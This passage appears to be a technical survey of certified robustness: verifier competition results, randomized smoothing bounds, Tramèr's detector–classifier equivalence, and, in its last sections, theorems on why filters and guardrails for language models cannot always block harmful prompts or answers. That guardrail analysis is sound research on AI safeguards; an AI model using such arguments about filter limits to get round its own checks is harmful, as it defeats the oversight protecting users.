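The highest certified accuracy in the table at radius 2/255 comes from a network trained with a mixed loss, as reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). All the networks except SortNet are ReLU networks, and every radius is measured in the l-infinity norm. A separate network was trained for each radius.

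| Training method or network | Clean (2/255) | Certified (2/255) | Clean (8/255) | Certified (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds only | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| Teacher's features (De Palma) | 81.6% | 64.4% | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| Teacher's outputs (Melis and colleagues) | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Mixed loss (Ladner and colleagues) | 83.5% | 66.0% | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

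At radius 2/255, the newer methods have raised certified accuracy by up to ten percentage points over interval training. At 8/255, they have improved clean accuracy but hardly changed certified accuracy. SortNet, a specialised network with Lipschitz constant 1, is clearly ahead at 8/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. The general theorems about relaxations do not establish this, since they are not about CIFAR-10.

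De Palma's adversarially trained teacher for perturbations of 8/255 had 78.2% clean accuracy and 41.6% empirical robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. With up to 600 seconds per image, the verifier certified none of the first 500 test images. The networks that learned from such teachers through certified training averaged 36.4% accuracy under the same attacks and 35.1% certified accuracy, so their robust accuracy is known to within about 1.3 points. However, their clean accuracy was 23 points lower than the teacher's, and their empirical robust accuracy was 5 points lower.

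The teacher and its students each have only seven layers. Much larger adversarially trained networks are more accurate under attack, so the gap between the best empirical and the best certified accuracy at 8/255 is wider than these figures show.

### When a complete verifier runs out of time

A complete verifier can run out of time before proving that a robust input is robust. The competition's organisers included networks trained with recent certified training methods because these networks are hard to verify. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

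| Network | Certified | Timed out | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| Wider | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |

The last column assumes that every image that timed out is robust. The wider network has lower certified accuracy, but it could be the more robust of the two. At 8/255, only about 1.3% of images timed out for either width, so more computing time could raise certified accuracy there by at most about 1.3 percentage points.

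α,β-CROWN also won the competition. It combines CROWN-type bounds with branch-and-bound and improves the bounds by gradient ascent. In the main track, it proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others. Vibecheck, a "vibe-coded" verifier, meaning that its developer built it largely by prompting an AI model, came a close second. The tools must supply a counterexample when they report a violation, but they do not yet have to supply a proof that others can check when they report that a property holds. Many of their algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, although computers round.

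The competition's networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, and some of its tasks let the attacker change only one pixel. Its inclusion does not mean that any tool could solve every task. The image classifiers in the main track had at most 7.4 million parameters. The vision transformers had fewer than 80,000, and their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60%.

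A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. One benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so there are far fewer input dimensions to search than for a photograph. Difficulty also depends on how many neurons are unstable and how loose the bounds are. Training can affect both, so two networks of the same size can take very different amounts of time to verify.

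### Proving robustness to a few changed pixels

In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, an l0 attacker has about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels to change. A verifier with a linear lower bound on the margin can avoid checking each choice, because each pixel contributes to the bound separately. Suppose the bound is 3 for the original image, and the five most damaging pixels can lower it by 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. Changing the worst three leaves a margin of at least 0.6, which proves robustness to three changes. Changing all five lowers the bound to −0.3, which does not prove robustness to five changes.

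*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) then splits the set of possible attacks into pieces, each requiring at least a certain number of the changed pixels to come from a chosen group. This rules out some combinations of damaging pixels and tightens the bound. Further splits shrink the group or fix another changed pixel. If the bound still fails once all the changed pixels are fixed, an exact solver takes over. The program tests a sample of pieces in advance to estimate which way of splitting will take the least time.

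Deng and colleagues tested the verifier mainly on small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, leaving out images with known adversarial examples within the pixel limit. At a limit of five pixels, it proved robustness for 87.2% of the remaining cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the best earlier verifier. Some of the unproved cases may also be robust, because the verifier had a time limit of 1,800 seconds.

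Proving robustness to six changed pixels was much harder. FocusBranch certified only 55 of 100 images even on the digit network where it certified the most. Box-NN, which Pal and colleagues designed to be easy to certify, has a median certified radius of 13 pixels on the same dataset. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tested one network on ten images, allowing up to three changed pixels, and proved robustness in four of the five cases that remained.

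## What does randomized smoothing certify, and how tight is its condition?

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common class. The larger that class's share of the votes, the larger the l2 radius within which provably no change to the input can alter the result. This is the largest radius that the vote shares alone can guarantee, although the true distance to the decision boundary may be greater. Because the method does not analyse the network's weights, it works on networks far too large for a verifier. Each certificate takes thousands of runs of the network and has a small chance of being wrong.

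### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing starts from a base classifier f, which can be any function from inputs to classes. The smoothed classifier g outputs the class that f is most likely to choose when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of the input. The certificate covers g, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy g instead of f.

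Earlier work had proved weaker guarantees for such votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest possible one. If f outputs the leading class with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, the answer of g is constant within an l2 radius of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. With two classes, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁). At a noise level of σ = 0.5, a top-class probability of p₁ = 0.9 gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and p₁ = 0.99 gives 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

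The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate has a typical length of about 194, or 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. But the noise's standard deviation along the direction an attacker picks is also 0.5, which is comparable to the radius.

### Why the worst base classifier is a half-space

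Suppose an attacker moves the input x by δ, which centres the noise at x + δ. We know only that the base classifier f returns "A" for 90% of the noisy inputs centred at x. To find how low A's share can fall, we look for the base classifier that fits this fact and returns "A" least often under the shifted noise.

That classifier gives other answers on 10% of the noise around x, in the region whose probability rises most when the centre moves by δ. The ratio of the new probability density to the old one depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. The worst classifier therefore answers "A" on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and something else everywhere beyond it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, proves that no other placement of the 10% gains more probability from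 the move.

With a noise level of 0.5, the flat boundary must be 0.64 from x to leave 10% of the noise beyond it. After a move of length r towards the boundary, A's share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ),

where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. A move of 0.3 reduces the share from 90% to 75%, and a move of 0.64 reduces it to exactly half. Any shorter move leaves "A" with a majority, which proves the two-class formula.

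Cohen and colleagues mention a later proof that connects smoothing with Lipschitz networks. It shows that, for any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues also prove that for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same class probabilities makes the smoothed classifier change its answer. The half-space is one example. The condition is therefore sufficient and necessary for a guarantee that must hold for every base classifier with those probabilities. If the base classifier is linear, smoothing leaves its answers unchanged, and R is the exact distance to the boundary.

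For most other base classifiers, the condition is only sufficient. For example, the theorem allows f to be random, so suppose f ignores its input and outputs "A" 90% of the time. The smoothed classifier then returns "A" everywhere and is robust at every radius, but its certified radius at a noise level of 0.5 is only 0.64.

To see how loose the bound is in practice, Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier. They found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of images and within twice the radius for 53%. So for about half of the images, the certified radius is at least half the true distance to the decision boundary. The other images may be robust beyond twice the certified radius, or the attack may have been too weak.

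With many classes, the usual procedure certifies a smaller radius than it could because it assumes that all the remaining votes go to a single rival. If "A" gets 60% of the votes and no other class gets more than 10%, then at a noise level of 0.5 the full formula gives a radius of 0.38, while the usual procedure gives 0.13. The full formula requires an upper bound on every rival's share, and with 1,000 classes this means splitting the allowed chance of error 1,000 ways. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reduces the effective number of classes on ImageNet to between 3 and 5, which makes these bounds less conservative.

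### Knowing more than the vote shares

Extra information about the base classifier rules out some of the worst cases. Suppose f is a decision tree with two splits, which answers "A" when one coordinate is between −0.82 and 0.82 and "B" otherwise. At 0, with a noise level of 0.5, "A" gets 90% of the votes, so the certified radius is again 0.64. Someone who knows the tree can calculate the vote at every other point and find that "A" keeps its majority up to a distance of about 0.82. Lee, Yuan and colleagues tightened smoothing certificates by using the known structure of decision trees.

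A large neural network is too complicated for this calculation, but a second set of samples can show part of its structure. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) take a second vote with a different noise distribution. In the tree example, if the second noise always lies between −0.82 and 0.82, the tree answers "A" on every sample. This interval contains 90% of the ordinary noise, which is A's entire share of the first vote, so the tree must answer "B" everywhere outside it. The two votes together determine the base classifier, and the certified radius rises to its true value of 0.82.

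Li and colleagues prove that a second distribution with this property exists for every two-class base classifier. But finding it requires knowing the region where the classifier answers "A", so in practice they use simpler distributions. With 100,000 samples divided equally between the two votes, their method raised certified accuracy at radius 2 from 13.7% to 18.7% on ImageNet and from 4.1% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 for networks trained on noisy images. *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023), a reproduction, got similar results. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise with the best training methods and the standard certificate does as well as their method or slightly better. Their proof needs a different type of noise, and existing training methods suit the standard certificate.

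### What the samples cost

A network's exact vote shares are impossible to compute, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. Their program classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the leading class, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on that class's probability that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is above ½, the program returns the radius that the bound certifies, and otherwise it abstains.

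The number of copies limits the certified radius, even when the base classifier assigns them all the same class. In that case, the 99.9% lower confidence bound on the class's probability is 0.001^(1/n) for n copies. For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. The limit is about 3.2σ for 10,000 copies and 4.3σ for a million.

Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more samples. The claim about samples seems overstated. When 100,000 copies vote unanimously, reducing the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million only lowers the limit from 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and doubling the number of copies restores it. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to the confidence level.

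Sampling also affects ordinary predictions, since a deployed system has to estimate the vote too. The certificate makes a wrong answer very unlikely, but an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can still bring the vote so close to a tie that the program usually abstains. On unattacked ImageNet photographs, the program abstained 12% of the time with 100 noisy copies and 1% of the time with 10,000.

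Computing time is a more serious problem. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for all 50,000 validation images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. *RRISE* instead trains a second network to predict the vote shares and calibrates its predictions so that the radii hold with high probability.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noisy runs with a calculation based on the network's local slope, and reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. Its confidence bound covers only the sampling from an approximate distribution, not the error in treating the network as linear. Its radii are therefore not comparable with those from votes over actual noisy runs, although the paper describes its certificates as formally valid.

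### Choosing the noise level

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to recognise. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, a noise level of 0.25 was best at radius 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered images. At radius 3, the best noise level was 1.0, which reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 44%.

The standard proof requires the same noise level at every input, because it compares votes at two points under the same noise. If the level were chosen separately for each input, an attacker might move the input to a point with a different level. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove that the noise level only has to be constant within the certified ball. They use one smoothed classifier to choose the level and another to choose the class. If the choice of level is certified to radius 0.7 and the class to radius 1.2, the final radius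 is 0.7, and the error probabilities of the two certificates add up. They also checked their proofs in the proof language Lean.

The gain so far is a compromise between noise levels. On ImageNet, the table compares the fine-tuned system with a fixed-noise pipeline that was not fine-tuned.

| Noise level | Certified at radius 1 | Certified at radius 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every image | 52.4% | 0% |
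| 1.0 for every image | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen for each image | 48.0% | 17.0% |

With 10,000 copies, a noise level of 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.6, which explains the zero. On CIFAR-10, choosing the noise level for each image raised the certification time from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds.

### High-dimensional images and other norms

An l2 certificate of radius R also covers every l-infinity change of up to R/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. For an ImageNet photograph, √d is about 388, so an l2 radius of 1 covers a change of less than one brightness level per pixel. Covering 8 levels would take an l2 radius of about 12.2. With 100,000 copies, the sampling limit would require a noise level of at least 3.2 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would obscure the image.

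Other noise distributions cannot remove this problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider any noise that guarantees a given l-infinity radius for all base classifiers. They prove that its variance must grow in proportion to d for 99% of the pixels. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, study noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates. For norms with exponent p above 2, they show that the largest certifiable radius shrinks in proportion to

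1/d^(1/2 − 1/p).

For l-infinity, this is 1/√d, the same rate as for Gaussian noise. Uniform noise within an l1 or l-infinity ball does worse. Li and colleagues list several other proofs of this barrier, including one in a 2020 paper by Yang and colleagues.

For l2 changes, the dimension matters much less. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a limit on the l2 radius that contains a factor of 5/√d, but this limit is relative to the length of the noise, which is about σ√d for Gaussian noise. The two factors of √d cancel, leaving a limit of roughly 5σ, which is above the sampling limit.

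The noise level can also rise with resolution. If we enlarge a picture from 56 by 56 pixels to 224 by 224, each original pixel becomes a block of 16, and averaging the block reduces the noise fourfold. Cohen and colleagues argue that the larger picture therefore tolerates four times as much noise, so its l2 radius can be four times as large. Since √d is four times as large too, the l-infinity radius stays the same. This works when the extra pixels are redundant. However, Li and colleagues note that in practice l2 radii are similar on small and large datasets, so the l-infinity radius shrinks.

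The barriers apply to certificates that use only the vote shares and must hold for every base classifier. The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) also limits the result to certificates without additional information. Double sampling relaxes this restriction. Li and colleagues prove that it certifies an l2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d if the base classifier is always correct on noise below a certain length, the noise is of a suitable type, and d is large enough. The matching l-infinity radius is 0.02σ, which no longer shrinks with dimension. At a noise level of 0.5, it is about 2.6 brightness levels. But the proof assumes exact vote shares, and estimating them from samples quickly removes most of the l2 radius's growth with dimension.

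### Removing the noise before classifying

Ordinary networks classify noisy images badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Denoised smoothing instead puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The certificate remains valid because the theorem holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. Such models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, so they already know how to denoise. At step t, the model expects the image multiplied by √αₜ plus noise of variance 1 − αₜ, where αₜ falls as the noise increases. The program picks the step at which

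σ² = (1 − αₜ)/αₜ

and multiplies the noisy image by √αₜ. On the model's own pixel scale, a noise level of 1 corresponds to the step where αₜ is ½.

A single denoising step gave better accuracy than the full sequence and is hundreds of times faster. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the first step uses all the available information about the original image, and that later steps only add invented detail. Without retraining, they certified 71.1% of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5, compared with 33% for an earlier denoiser built for the purpose.

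Denoised images still differ from the clean images the classifier was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) search for the noise that misleads the classifier most after imperfect denoising, and fine-tune the classifier on the resulting images. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) drop the separate denoiser. They train one network to give an image and its noisy versions similar internal features, then fine-tune it to classify.

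The tables give certified accuracy by l2 radius. A change of l2 length 1 could alter ten pixel values by 80 brightness levels each, or 1,000 values by 8 each. Figures in the same row can come from different noise levels, so there may be no single classifier that achieves all of them.

| ImageNet | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
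| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
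| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 73.4% | 61.4% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest ImageNet figures, but they tested on a sample of 100 images, so the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. They also certify 29% of images at radius 3. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 result is still the best in the table at the two smaller radii, partly because it used a larger classifier and extra training data.

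Lei and colleagues made the biggest improvement in speed. Their network in the table takes 1 minute 41 seconds to certify an ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies. A smaller one takes 6 seconds with 10,000 copies and certifies 62.6% of images at radius 0.5. Earlier diffusion methods took about 4 to 52 minutes with 10,000 copies. On ImageNet, the method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) is also 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion pipelines, but less accurate. Lipschitz networks still need far less computation, but LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1, less than half the percentage for any of the newer smoothed classifiers in the table.

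## Is detecting adversarial inputs easier than classifying them?

A detector is a classifier that may also reject an input as suspect. In principle, the option to reject at most doubles the size of the changes a classifier can withstand, even though detection looks easier because a detector doesn't have to work out what an altered input originally was. Anyone with a detector that withstands changes of a given size can turn it into a classifier that withstands changes half as large, although the classifier may be far too slow to use. This equivalence doesn't hold for systems that generate text, where whether a perfect filter exists depends on the rule it has to enforce.

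### Robustness with a reject option

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) defines a detector as robust at an input x with label y, within radius r, if it outputs y at x and either outputs y or rejects at every other input within r of x. The robust risk with detection is the share of inputs at which the detector is not robust. Rejecting an unaltered input counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything has a risk of 100%.

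The option to reject inputs lets a detector be robust on some data where no classifier can be. With finitely many inputs, a classifier needs the classes to be more than 2r apart, but a detector only needs them to be more than r apart, because it can classify those exact inputs and reject everything else. In the earlier example, with inputs at 0 and 1.5 and a radius of 1, a detector can reject the midpoint.

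### From a detector to a classifier

The same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. One or two flipped bits never turn one codeword into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. To correct errors, the receiver picks the nearest codeword, which works only if at most one bit has flipped.

Tramèr builds a classifier from a detector in much the same way. Given an input z, the classifier runs the detector and outputs the detector's label if the detector accepts z. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches within r/2 of z for any input that the detector accepts and outputs the detector's label for that input. If there is no such input, the classifier guesses.

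Suppose the detector is robust at x within r, and an attacker moves x to a point z at most r/2 away. The classifier searches the inputs within r/2 of z, all of which are within r of x. The detector either gives these inputs the correct label y or rejects them, so the search cannot find a wrong label. The search will find an accepted input, because x itself is within r/2 of z and the detector accepts it. The classifier is therefore robust at x within r/2. On unaltered inputs, it is at least as accurate as the detector, because it repeats all the detector's correct answers.

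### From a classifier to a detector

For the reverse direction, we start with a classifier that is robust at x within r/2. Given an input z, the detector searches within r/2 of z for a point that the classifier labels differently from z. If it finds one, it rejects z. Otherwise, it returns the classifier's label for z.

The detector accepts x because the classifier outputs y throughout the ball of radius r/2 around x. Suppose an attacker moves x to a point z up to r away and the detector accepts z. The classifier must then output a single label throughout the ball of radius r/2 around z. The midpoint between x and z lies in both balls, so that label must be y.

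Tramèr states this result for every distance measure, but the proof needs a midpoint, which does not always exist under l0. In the three-bit code, majority voting corrects one flip. Since there are no half flips, it is robust within 1.5 flips, so the theorem implies that a detector exists for three flips. But no detector can detect three flips, because they turn 000 into 111. The result holds for l1, l2 and l-infinity, and for l0 when r is even.

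### What carries over

Both constructions leave the trained model unchanged and modify only inference. They therefore need no extra training data, so detection at radius r requires as much data as classification at r/2. However, they involve searching a ball around the input, which is computationally intractable in general for a deep network.

Turning a detector into a classifier preserves accuracy on unaltered inputs, but turning a classifier into a detector does not, because the detector rejects every input within r/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. If a classifier is right on 90% of unaltered inputs but robust on only 60%, the resulting detector is right on 60% of unaltered inputs.

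Limits that hold for every classifier, however slow, also apply to detectors at twice the radius. In the example by Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier with 99% accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19% against an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.2. The same limit applies to a detector with 99% accuracy if the attacker can shift each feature by 0.4. Tramèr's paper gives the detector's radius as half the original instead of twice, which seems to be a mistake.

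Limits on computing time do not extend to detectors in this way. Bubeck and colleagues construct artificial tasks in which no efficient learner can find a robust classifier. An efficiently learned detector for these tasks would not contradict their result, because the classifier built from it would be slow.

### An audit of published detectors

Tramèr used the equivalence to check how plausible published results were. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255 implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. The best classifier at the time, trained without extra data, reached about 79%.

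The audit covered 14 detectors. Where a paper reported only separate error rates, Tramèr added them up, which can overstate the risk because it may count some inputs twice. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector misclassified 5% of unaltered images, raised false alarms on 20% and missed 19% of attacks. Its claimed robust accuracy at an l2 radius of 4 was therefore at least 56%, but the best classifier reached 10% at a radius of 2. The table gives six more results.

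| Dataset and norm | Detector's radius | Detector's claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l2 | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

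The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the state of the art, usually by a wide margin. One paper claimed robustness on handwritten digits at an l2 radius of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed to make changes that large can often replace one digit with another.

Most of the papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade them. Others used adaptive attacks that were probably too weak. Researchers later broke many of these detectors with stronger attacks.

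The audit does not prove any particular claim wrong, because a classifier with unlimited time per input might be much more robust than the fast ones in the last column. Tramèr doubts that it would be, partly because adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, which suggests that robustness is limited by a lack of data rather than computing time. This seems a good reason to be suspicious of the claims, but it rests on experience with current methods.

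### Rejecting whatever has no certificate

Any certification method can replace the slow search. The detector tries to certify each input at radius r/2. It outputs the classifier's label if it succeeds and rejects the input otherwise. By the midpoint argument, the detector is then robust within r at every input that the classifier labels correctly and the method can certify at r/2.

The largest LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10 has 68.6% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 72/255 when used as an ordinary classifier. If it instead rejects every image it cannot certify at 36/255, it becomes a detector that is provably robust at 72/255 on 81.7% of images. But its accuracy on unaltered images falls from 92.7% to 81.7%, because it rejects some images, 11% of the total, that it had classified correctly.

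A detector that rejects every input it cannot certify will reject many more inputs when the certificates are loose. The verifier could not certify De Palma's adversarially trained teacher network on any of the images tested, so such a detector would have rejected them all. Failure to certify an image is also not evidence that it was attacked.

Tramèr compared the best certified classifier at the time with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, using l-infinity perturbations of CIFAR-10 images. The classifier had 39% certified accuracy at radius 4/255, and the detector had 37% at 8/255. When both radii were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255. The factor of two therefore described the certified methods of the time well. The theorem does not guarantee such a close match, since with enough computing time one can certify any robust input.

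The definition of robustness with detection treats every rejection of an altered input as a success. This is reasonable for a mail filter that can hold a suspicious file for inspection. It is less reasonable for a car that rejects its camera's image of an altered stop sign, because the car must still either brake or keep going.

### When many answers are correct

Randomized smoothing tries to give the right answer without checking whether anyone has altered the input. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, call this mitigation and compare it with detection. In their model, a trainer releases a model and an attacker with limited computing power sends it any inputs, not just small perturbations of ordinary ones. Under detection, the defender must flag the inputs unless the model's answers are right. Under mitigation, the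 defender may also compute new answers, using private information or fresh data, and must flag the inputs only if those answers are wrong. In both cases, the defender may flag ordinary inputs only rarely.

For classification, a defender can turn a detector into a mitigation method and vice versa. A detector becomes a mitigation method if it returns the model's own answers along with its flag. To turn mitigation into detection, the defender runs the mitigation method and flags the inputs if too many of its answers differ from the model's. Each input has only one correct class, so the answers must differ wherever the mitigation method is right and the model is wrong. This construction is efficient, unlike Tramèr's, but it weakens the error guarantee by a constant factor.

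The comparison fails when an input has many valid answers. Two good summaries of an article will almost certainly differ, so a defender who flagged every difference would flag nearly everything. Gluch and Goldwasser prove that, under several cryptographic assumptions, no other construction works in general either, because there is a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

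In their task, every question has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to a question at level k is a question at level k + √k or above. A model trained on about 10,000 examples can answer questions up to level 10,000, so an attacker can use its answers to reach questions at about level 10,100, which are slightly too hard for the model. A defender can answer these after sampling on the order of 100 fresh examples. Detection fails because encryption makes the harder questions look like ordinary ones. The task is very artificial, and the theorem does not show that mitigation beats detection for today's language models.

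Developers of language models often use one filter to check prompts and another to check answers. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove, again under cryptographic assumptions, that neither filter can always work efficiently. For some language models, a filter cannot distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. In some settings, a filter cannot recognise harmful answers even with more computing time than the model.

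Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways, but they conclude that filters cannot make a model safe without access to its internals. Their theorems support only the narrower conclusion that no efficient filtering method works for every possible model. A particular model may still have a good filter, just as undetectable backdoors do not make every classifier fragile.

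### Which rules a filter can enforce exactly

Even with unlimited time, a filter cannot enforce some rules perfectly. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a guard as a program that blocks or passes each output. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes all others. They prove that, for a model that can produce every finite string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always determines correctly whether an output is forbidden.

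The condition is sufficient because an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. It is necessary because we can build such an algorithm from any exact guard. To decide whether a string is forbidden, we try prompts and random seeds one after another until the model produces that string, then use the guard's output as the answer. The search always ends because the model can produce every string.

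If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could list them as exceptions and get an exact guard. A guard that blocks every forbidden output must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a policy that forbids exactly those programs that would perform a harmful action when run is undecidable. Suppose a program first carries out a harmless computation and performs the harmful action once that computation ends. Deciding whether the policy forbids this program means deciding whether the computation ends, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this in every case. A policy that forbids every false statement of arithmetic and no true one is also undecidable.

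An exact guard corresponds to a sound and complete verifier, except that for an undecidable policy no amount of computing time is enough.

The theorem's main assumption is that the model can produce every finite string. This is false for a model with a maximum output length. Such a model has only finitely many possible outputs, so a list of the forbidden ones would in principle be an exact guard, though the list could be far too long to write down.

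Watching what a program does can also be easier than judging its text. If the policy names a set of harmful actions, a monitor that can observe and stop every action can enforce the policy exactly by stopping the program whenever its next action is in the set. Monitoring does not help if the violation is delivering a text that an undecidable policy forbids, since the monitor then has to judge the text.

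### The argument from incompleteness

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) reaches a broader conclusion, that some adversarial prompts will evade any given policy. The paper appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. In June, NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced it as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic that a program can list leaves some true statements unproved.

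Vassilev shows that a checker that verifies proofs about forbidden prompts cannot verify some true statement of the form "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a forbidden prompt. If the checker could verify such a statement for a large n, a short program could search through all the proofs, find the first valid proof of such a statement and output its x. If n is a million, the program needs only about 20 bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code. The program would then be shorter than n, which contradicts the statement it found a proof of.

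This is a known result about how far a string can be compressed, but a filter can work without proving anything about compression. For example, a text search can block every prompt that contains a certain word, even though there are infinitely many such prompts and the checker cannot prove how incompressible some of them are. The theorem therefore does not imply that any forbidden prompt gets past the filter.

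The proof also relies on a program that lists all the forbidden prompts up to any given length. Such a program can exist only if an algorithm can decide which prompts are forbidden. The reasoning of Amer and colleagues then implies that an exact filter exists, which is the opposite of Vassilev's conclusion.

Vassilev gives a second version for models that limit prompt length. Such a model has finitely many possible prompts, so a list of the forbidden ones would again be an exact, though impractical, filter.

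If a policy is undecidable and the model can produce every string, no exact guard exists. This follows from the theorem of Amer and colleagues, not from Vassilev's. A guard can still stop all forbidden material if it also blocks some permitted material. NIST recommends continuing to look for prompts that defeat the guardrails, updating the guardrails, and limiting the damage when they fail. The long record of successful attacks is reason enough to follow this advice.

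### How often filters fail

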